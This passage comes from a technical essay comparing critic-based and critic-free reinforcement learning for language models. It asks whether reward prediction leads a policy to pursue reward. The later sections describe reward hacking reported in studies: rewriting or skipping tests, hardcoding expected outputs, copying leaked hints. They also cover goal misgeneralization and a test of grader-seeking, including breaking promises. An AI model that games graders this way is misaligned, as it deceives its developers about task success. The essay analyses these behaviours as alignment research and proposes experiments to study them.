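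DAPO, also from 2025, still divides by the standard deviation. DAPO's objective, as given in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), averages over all the tokens in a group, so long responses count for more than short ones, and it uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. It also omits the KL penalty and raises the upper clip on the probability ratio. With the usual clip of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates. *AgentMath* (2025), which adopts the last two changes, explains that the higher clip helps the policy learn unlikely tokens that matter for complex reasoning.

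### Why developers dropped critics

The simplest reason to remove the critic is to save memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. By the earlier estimate, training a separate critic for a 7B policy takes about 112 GB. In RLVR without a KL penalty, removing the critic can leave the policy as the only model in the run.

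The critic also needs its own learning rate, warm-up and starting weights, and even after tuning it may predict poorly. *DeepSeekMath* notes that usually only the last token receives a score, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Later measurements supported this concern by finding that critic predictions were nearly flat, although repaired critics have since beaten GRPO in their developers' own tests.

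Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that noise is less of a problem when fine-tuning a language model. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy, whose updates vary widely, so a critic that reduces the variance is worth some bias. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. If the policy samples a token that had probability 0.99, the update to that token's logit is only 0.01 times the advantage, so most tokens add little noise.

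To test this, they trained a Llama 7B model with PPO at four values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic reduces variance least, and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This result fits their argument, but it would also occur if the critic were inaccurate, because a lower $\lambda$ relies more on its predictions. If low $\lambda$ worked well when the test was repeated with accurate Monte Carlo values in place of the critic, the critic's errors would explain the drop in reward.

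They then compared complete methods on summarisation and dialogue. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
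| REINFORCE | Average of all earlier rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses | The other three responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but the table gives little evidence that the critic caused PPO's lower scores. In the Llama experiment, 20.3 of the 32.1 points came from setting $\lambda$ to 1 and removing clipping, with the critic still in place. Replacing the critic with a running average of rewards and treating the whole response as one action added only 0.3 to 3 points. The rest came from RLOO's comparison of responses within a group, and possibly from sampling more responses.

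PPO may also have performed unusually badly in these runs. On the dialogue task, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. On summaries, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reached nearly 80% with PPO and a Pythia model of the same size, though with a different judge.

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modeling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. Their models used a 512-token context, so the conclusion may not hold for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens or for agents that take hundreds of steps.

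### What a single score costs

A single advantage for the whole response doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones in the same solution. If a response contains nine correct steps and then a fatal error, GRPO makes all ten steps less likely. The average update is still correct, because good steps appear more often in successful responses, but the difference only becomes clear over many responses.

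For example, suppose a solution succeeds 60% of the time if it starts with one approach and 40% if it starts with another, and the policy chooses each half the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the first approach has a true advantage of 0.1. But each response that uses it gets an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, ignoring noise in the group mean. It takes about 100 such responses for the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero. An exact critic at $\lambda = 0$ would give 0.1 every time.

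*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the later ones. This distinguishes between steps, but it replaces the critic with another learned model, which judges the steps. In their survey, Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models still assign credit from the full return.

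Group baselines also require at least two responses per prompt, and usually many more. PPO can already sample that many, as NVIDIA's example does with 16, but the extra sampling is a serious burden when a single attempt takes hundreds of terminal commands.

A group in which every reward is equal teaches the policy nothing. Every centred reward is zero, and so is the standard deviation, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

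$$p^k + (1-p)^k .$$

For a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, four responses all receive the same reward 32% of the time. This is mainly an issue when rewards come from checking answers, because a reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still give none, because the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never. As a policy improves, more of its groups become entirely correct, so the share that gives no signal can grow during training.

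DAPO replaces these groups with new ones, which requires more sampling. Bay and Yearick found that DAPO needed 3.5 times as many samples in a simulation that represented the policy for each problem by a single number. Selecting groups also distorts the baseline. For a problem with a 5% success rate and groups of eight, the average success rate in the groups DAPO keeps is about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. However, the selection shouldn't change the direction of the update on average, since the discarded groups would have added nothing to it.

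### What the switch changes in the policy's features

Apart from any KL penalty, GRPO trains the model only to make successful responses more likely and failed ones less likely, so no reward-prediction loss shapes the trunk directly.

But in InstructGPT and most later PPO systems, the value loss could not train features into the policy, because the critic was a separate network. The critic influenced the policy only indirectly, through the advantages, and this influence is strongest at a low $\lambda$. Switching from such a system to GRPO changes the advantages and removes that influence.

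Having no critic doesn't always mean having no value loss. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, train the policy's own token probabilities to predict reward. They start from a known property of the best policy under a KL penalty. For tokens that receive no reward themselves,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) + \beta\,\text{KL}(s_t),$$

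where $\text{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. If a token raises the value, the best policy gives it more probability than the reference model does. Adding up these log-ratios along a response therefore gives a running estimate of value without a value head.

VIMPO applies the same formula to the policy during training. The total for a finished response should equal its reward minus the group's average reward $\bar R$, which gives the loss

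$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\text{KL}(s_t)\Big) - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2 .$$

A stop-gradient holds the KL term fixed. The gradient of $L_V$ reaches every layer of the policy, so this is a reward regression that changes the policy's weights. But it differs from a value head's loss in an important way. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the sum is zero. One step of gradient descent then moves the policy along

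$$\beta\,(R - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the ordinary mean-centred policy gradient, scaled by $\beta$.

The two updates diverge only as the sum approaches its target, and in the paper's main runs that target is far away. With $\beta = 0.0005$ and a centred reward of 0.75 for a success, the log-ratios must exceed the KL terms by 1,500 in total to reach the target. Even over the maximum response length of 4,096 tokens, that is an average of 0.37 per token. So for much of the training, the value loss probably acts more like a policy gradient than a critic's regression. It also doesn't require the policy to represent how hard a prompt is, because the group average supplies that.

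VIMPO adds a PPO-style update that uses each token's log-ratio, minus the KL term, as that token's advantage. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the complete method averaged 39.5% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2%. They ran each experiment once and didn't compare VIMPO with PPO. Benchmark scores don't measure whether reward became easier to read from the policy's activations.

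The methods differ in how reward prediction can affect the policy, but in all of them the policy's own updates also change its trunk.

| Method | Loss that predicts reward | Does that loss change the policy's weights? | Source of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared trunk | Value loss | Yes | Rewards and critic |
| PPO, shared trunk with a stop-gradient | Value loss | No | Rewards and critic |
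| PPO, separate critic | Value loss | No | Rewards and critic |
| RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO | None | – | Rewards of the group |
| VIMPO | Regression on log-ratios | Yes | The policy's log-ratios |

### What the policy gradient can still teach

The policy gradient has no term for predicting reward, but it can strengthen a value feature that helps the policy choose better tokens. Suppose half of a policy's partial solutions are sound and half contain an error, and the policy can either continue or recheck its work. Rechecking a sound solution slightly lowers the chance of success because it uses up some of the length limit.

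| Choice | Success if sound | Success if flawed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Always recheck | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Recheck only flawed solutions | 80% | 50% | 65% |

A policy that can distinguish the two cases can gain 5 points over the best fixed choice. GRPO gives higher rewards to responses that recheck at the right time, so its updates favor whatever features make that possible. These features would also help a probe predict success, although separating the two cases doesn't require an accurate probability.

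GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It therefore doesn't strengthen a feature that records only how hard the prompt is, unless hard prompts call for different tokens, such as a longer plan. Critics trained with a value loss seem to learn prompt difficulty first. A shared critic and a critic-free method might therefore strengthen different value features, even if a probe could predict reward equally well from both policies.

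### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev and colleagues go further. They use their hypothesis that backpropagation carries an approximate value signal to explain why GRPO works without a critic.

Their argument starts with an idealised model in which the state, the action and the reward are continuous quantities, each a smooth function of what came before. Random noise enters from outside, with a distribution that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Backpropagation can then follow the return $R_t$ from step $t$ all the way back to an earlier state, and the resulting slope, averaged over the noise, is the slope of the value function:

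$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial R_t}{\partial s_t}\,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big] = \frac{\partial V^\pi(s)}{\partial s} .$$

GRPO multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by an advantage and never differentiates the reward. The paper assumes that each action is the policy's preferred action plus noise of a fixed shape. Under that assumption, GRPO's gradient agrees on average with the gradient from differentiating the reward, as long as clipping is inactive and the advantages act as constants.

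A language model doesn't fit this description, because it samples discrete tokens and backpropagation stops at the sampling step. But gradients also flow between positions through attention, and Asadulaev and colleagues propose that this flow approximates the one in the smooth model. They bound the part lost at each sampling step by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. A model that is nearly certain of its next token loses little.

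Gradients do flow back through attention, but the rest of the argument has several weak points. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is $0.25C$ for an even choice between two tokens and about $0.1C$ when the entropy is 0.1. The bound is loosest where the policy is undecided, and those choices often determine whether a solution succeeds.

The derivation has gaps too. The identity linking the two kinds of gradient holds for continuous actions with added noise, but the proof applies it to discrete tokens without showing that it still holds. The proof also applies the identity to the advantage multiplied by the token's reward, while GRPO's update contains only the advantage. When the reward comes at the end, that product is zero for every token but the last.

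Another problem is that the paper defines its signal as the gradient on the final-layer hidden state, where the gradient from later tokens is zero. The paper says that later positions influence the signal through attention, but by its own description of a transformer, each layer takes its input from the layer below, so later positions never use an earlier position's final-layer state. Defining the signal on lower layers could fix this, but the theorem would have to be reworked.

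The experiments test a prediction of the theory rather than the mechanism. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of the open model OLMo-2 1B and trained each for 10 to 30 steps with GRPO. The task was to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the correct label. They used each checkpoint's gradients and room for improvement to calculate a score meant to predict how much it would gain.

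The score's rank correlation with the actual gain was about 0.60. With only 20 checkpoints, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and checkpoints from one training run aren't independent. Adding the starting reward to the score gave a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward, but the starting reward is part of the final reward. The paper describes the setup as partly toy-like. Because the answer is a single label, the task can't test whether attention carries credit back through a long solution.

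A more direct test would train two copies of a model with GRPO on long maths problems and, in one, block the gradients that pass between positions through attention. If those gradients help assign credit, the blocked copy should learn more slowly, though blocking them could also slow learning for other reasons. Another test would slightly change an intermediate hidden state in a partial solution, sample many continuations, and check whether the success rate changes as predicted from the backpropagated gradient.

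Even if the hypothesis passed both tests, GRPO might not train a policy to represent expected reward, because a value gradient doesn't include the level of expected reward. If the policy's chance of success is 0.9 on one problem and 0.1 on another, and a small change to the hidden state would raise both by 0.05, the value gradient is the same for both problems, but a value head has to output 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

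## Does a policy that can predict reward therefore pursue it?

A policy can contain an accurate prediction of reward without selecting outputs to increase that reward. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to turn such a prediction into a goal. A critic could matter here because training one that shares a trunk with the policy teaches the policy's network to predict reward, and because some systems keep the critic after training and use it to choose actions.

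### Success, score and preference

Predicting reward can mean predicting whether an answer will be correct, or predicting the score a grader (a program, a reward model or a person) will give it. Correctness and score differ when the grader makes mistakes. For example, a programming task might have a faulty test that expects the wrong output.

| Response | Correct? | Passes the faulty test? |
|---|---|---|
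| A working program | Yes | No |
| A program that just prints what the test expects | No | Yes |

A probe for success should give the first response a higher value than the second, and a probe for score should do the reverse. Most of the probes described so far could be measuring either one, because the reward in those experiments was correctness.

Random grading errors wouldn't separate them either. If a grader accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, the expected score from a partial response is

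$$V_{\text{score}} = V_{\text{success}} + 0.1\,(1 - V_{\text{success}}) = 0.1 + 0.9\,V_{\text{success}} .$$

Each value is then a linear function of the other, so a linear probe for success is also a probe for score. This linear relationship fails only if the grader's mistakes depend on the response's content, as with the faulty test. A critic trained in such an environment learns to predict the score, so in a shared trunk its value loss could strengthen features that track the grader's weaknesses.

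Even a probe that could read the predicted score perfectly from the policy's activations wouldn't show that the policy prefers high-scoring responses. A policy might predict that a faulty test will reject its program and submit the program anyway. To find out whether it prefers responses because they score well, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its choices change to match.

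### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Under this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer even if nothing in its network represents reward.

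His main argument is that reward during training strengthens the habits and reasoning that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and picking it up, making it more likely to act the same way in similar situations. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button when it earned the reward, there was no button-related reasoning to strengthen.

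The policy gradient fits this description, because the policy never receives the reward as an input. Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he removed this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. In the revised version, he says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

Turner argues that training selects equally for high reward and for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects just as much as getting rewards. This is his reply to the common objection that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

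He also argues that an agent that already cares about putting trash away would have a reason to avoid the button. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the agent would then put away less trash. This argument works only if the agent understands how training will change it and plans accordingly, which is a lot to assume about an ordinary policy.

Turner limits his claim to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan by searching through possible futures, and he expects some agents to value reward weakly. He also says he hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about the grader can appear early and be reinforced like any other reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks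 reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

When the policy and value head share a trunk, the value loss can also strengthen reward predictions that the policy wasn't using. But this loss favors accurate predictions rather than high ones, so if the policy began to pursue reward as well as predict it, the cause would have to be the policy's own updates or side effects of changing the shared layers.

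### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, defends the opposite expectation. Its post on a "behavioral selection model" starts from the principle that training favors motivations that lead to behavior which gets those motivations selected. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A reward-seeker does not have to work out, as an agent with an unrelated goal would, that scoring well in training serves its goal.

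The argument is strongest when the grader makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. If 5% of programming tasks have a faulty test, a policy that always writes correct programs scores 95%, while one that writes whatever the tests accept can score 100%. Turner's point that reward and the things that usually accompany it are equally favored doesn't fully apply here, because only the second policy gets the reward on the faulty tasks.

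Variety in the training tasks may also affect whether a policy pursues reward. A habit such as checking the units in a physics problem helps on only a few tasks, while asking what the grader wants could help on all of them. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) considers training one network on many different tasks with human feedback. *Physics of RL* studies the effect of variety in a mathematical toy model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to dominate after training. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed approximately follows a power law. If the slope were −1, making the reasoning ten times rarer would require ten times as much variety. The toy model doesn't show where real language models lie relative to this boundary.

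Turner anticipated the point about variety. He agrees that a broad range of tasks could reinforce reasoning about reward in many contexts, but argues that it would reinforce doing the rewarded activities just as strongly. A policy could also learn a different general goal, such as doing what the prompt asks. That goal would work on every task with a sound grader, so the dispute again depends on how often the grader is wrong and whether the policy can detect the errors.

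A policy might also pursue something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes an AI that pursues high reward on the current episode from one that pursues high reinforcement for each action. The reinforcement for an action is its advantage, so the critic would help set what the second kind of AI pursued, even if the critic were a separate network and no value loss reached the policy.

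### Critics that help to choose actions

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives the critic a more direct role in agents that plan by imagining possible futures and choosing among them. Such an agent usually can't apply the real reward function to an imagined future, so it uses a learned value function instead. It then pursues whatever the value function rates highly. If that function wrongly gives a high value to touching a wall, the agent will plan to touch walls.

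Some planning agents consult the real reward. For example, a game program can search to the end of a game and check who won. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That argument conflicts with Turner's essay less than it seems to, because the essay covers only methods without planning.

A PPO critic normally doesn't help choose tokens. It affects the policy only through the updates it helps to calculate, and after training the developer can delete it without changing any token probabilities. The same is true of a value head that shares a trunk with the policy. The trunk keeps any changes the value loss made to it, but no part of the model compares possible tokens by their predicted values. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) notes that most developers discard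 the critic, and shows what happens when it is kept.

Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose each token. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, repeating four steps:

1. It moves down the tree, choosing tokens by a formula that combines predicted return with the policy's probabilities, until it reaches a text it hasn't examined.
2. It adds the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
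3. The critic predicts the return from that text. If the text is finished, the search uses its actual reward instead.
4. The search updates the estimates on the path back to the start.

After a set number of repetitions, usually 50, the program picks the next token according to how often the search visited each option. From state $s$, the formula in the first step selects the token with the highest

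$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')} ,$$

where $Q$ comes from the critic's predictions and any rewards found, $N(s)$ counts visits to the current text, $N(s')$ counts visits to the text after token $a$, and $c$ is a constant.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy gives the highest probability to "bad", but the search selects "person". Suppose the policy gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, their estimated returns are 0.2 and 0.8, and the search has visited them 10 and 5 times out of 16 visits to the current text. With $c = 1$, "bad" scores about 0.42 and "person" about 0.87, so the search explores "person" further despite its much lower probability under the policy.

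The next table shows how often the text had the sentiment that the task asked for.

| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 finished texts, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% |

The policy's weights were the same in all three rows. The critic had already shaped them during training, yet using it during generation raised the success rate by 34 and 26 points. A critic can therefore contain much information that the policy doesn't act on. Some of the gain may come from the search itself, including the real rewards of any finished texts it reaches. But the critic contributed too, because success rates and fluency were lower when Liu and colleagues replaced it with the reward model.

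In a chatbot experiment without a search, the team used only the critic's values to choose among the policy's most likely tokens at each step. The average reward fell to 0.89, compared with 1.72 for the policy alone and 1.75 for PPO-MCTS. This fits the earlier finding that critics are poor at comparing neighbouring steps. A policy that chose each token by such a critic's predictions could earn less reward than one that ignored them.

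Pursuing predicted reward harder also made negative texts less on topic. Human raters found the PPO-MCTS version more on topic in 30% of comparisons and the ordinary version in 50%. By the team's simplest estimate, PPO-MCTS with 50 repetitions per token is about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling. A language model trained with PPO and sampled in the ordinary way therefore isn't an agent of the kind Byrnes describes, unless its own layers have learned to do something like this search.

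### When the policy and critic disagree

A policy and critic can learn different things even when they share a trunk and train on the same rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the policy and critic on top of one convolutional network.

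In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the team tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the problem much less common.

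Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. So the critic had mostly learned to predict reward from the wall.

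They then made the wall permeable. The critic's prediction was typically highest just before the agent touched the wall, so an agent trying to stay where the prediction was high would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. The policy had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

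The critic's predictions had no effect during the test because there were no updates. If training had continued, they would have changed this behavior. Suppose the critic predicted 9 just before the wall and 5 on the other side. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999 and no reward for the move, the prediction error would be $0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4$, and PPO would make running through the wall less likely.

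This is direct evidence that a value prediction in a shared network need not guide the policy's choices. But it comes from a small network in an unfamiliar situation, and a language model has far more existing knowledge from which to form a goal. The experiment also didn't vary the critic's training, so we don't know whether a stop-gradient would have changed the policy's behavior at the wall.

### Reward hacking without a critic

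Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as printing the expected answers to a test. Models trained with RLOO or GRPO learn to do this even though neither method trains a critic, so training a critic isn't necessary for reward hacking.

The clearest case is in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which trained models with RLOO on maths and programming tasks that contained loopholes. One loophole was a hint about the answer, leaked in the prompt. A response counted as a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole in place but would have failed without it. To identify such responses, the team gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it still solved the problem. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to copy the hint and failed when the team removed or replaced it.

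*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes another case, in which models trained with GRPO on LeetCode problems could also rewrite the tests that scored them. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. During roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but most attempts failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests either. Because these attempts came so early, they probably owed more to what the models already knew than to what GRPO had taught them.

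*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO in a more extreme environment. The environment contains 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution to the stated problem should fail. A model can pass by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The control is the same environment with these loopholes closed.

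These models had already been through instruction tuning, and an earlier stage of training could in principle have included a critic, but the training with the loopholes did not. The hint-copying result in particular shows that a policy can learn to exploit a loophole from its own updates. A shared critic might still help a model learn the same hacks faster or carry them over to more tasks.

A hack also doesn't show what the model is aiming at. Copying a hint could be a narrow habit, learned because it worked. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence of a broader tendency. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked 4% of the time before training and 41% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a different task. The training task let models override the program that checked their answers, whereas on HumanEval they hardcoded answers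 to visible tests. The paper concludes that models generalize a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards. But they might instead have learned that shortcuts in code are acceptable, without representing a score.

### Does behavior follow beliefs about the grader?

A test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to measuring preference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents imply that the grader rewards one style of code, such as list comprehensions, while the developer prefers another, such as for-loops. The second copy's documents swap the two styles.

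The grader gap is how much more often the first copy writes list comprehensions than the second does. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer's preference instead would have a negative gap. The grader and the developer always disagree, so the model can't satisfy both.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat. In a test of honesty, the late checkpoint's willingness to break a promise also depended much more on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded.

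This is better evidence of pursuing a score than a successful probe would be, because the experiment changes the model's belief and measures its choice. It fits the Redwood argument better than the view that models learn only task-specific habits. But the test doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other reason.

We can't draw any conclusions about critics from the study, because it doesn't report how OpenAI trained o3 or whether a critic was involved. The same is true of the reports it cites of other frontier models reasoning about their graders. One of its validation tests does show that a preference for the grader can be added in a training stage without a value loss. The team used supervised fine-tuning to make copies of gpt-oss-120b that each favored the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the test correctly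 identified the favored authority. But the team added this preference deliberately, and the model's earlier training may have involved a critic.

### An experiment that would isolate the critic

Researchers would need matched runs in an environment where score and correctness sometimes differ to test whether training a critic makes a policy more likely to pursue its score. The closest existing results don't test this, since LaPha's stop-gradient comparison measured accuracy and the zeroing experiments removed coordinates that the model needed to solve problems at all.

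The earlier test of value features, which adds a value head that doesn't supply the advantages, would also work here. Three GRPO runs could start from the same model, and the extra head would predict the score.

| Run | Extra value head | Does the value loss change the policy's trunk? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent critic | No | – |
| Gradient-blocked critic | Yes, behind a stop-gradient | No |
| Shared critic | Yes | Yes |

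The first two policies should behave alike, apart from random variation, so comparing them checks the setup. Researchers could measure the critic's indirect influence by adding a fourth run in which a separate critic supplies the advantages.

Most training tasks should have sound tests, and some should have faulty ones, so that the value head learns where score and correctness differ. After training, researchers would give each policy new tasks with unfamiliar loopholes and count how often it chose a high-scoring wrong answer over a correct one. They would also measure the grader gap to check whether those choices depended on the policy's beliefs about the score.

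Such a comparison could easily show a difference by chance. If one policy finds a loophole early, GRPO will reinforce the hack and the runs will diverge for reasons unrelated to the critic. Each design therefore needs several runs, and the policies should be compared at similar levels of hacking in training as well as at the same step. If hacking rates on the new tasks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs of each design would give a standard error of about 6 points for the difference, so an effect of 10 points would still be uncertain.

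Another control would be to train the extra head to predict something unrelated to reward, such as response length. If this increased hacking as much as predicting the score did, the cause would be the disturbance to the shared layers, not the reward information. If the shared critic made the score easier to read from the policy's activations but left the policy's choices and grader gap unchanged, the policy would have learned to predict its reward better without pursuing it more.
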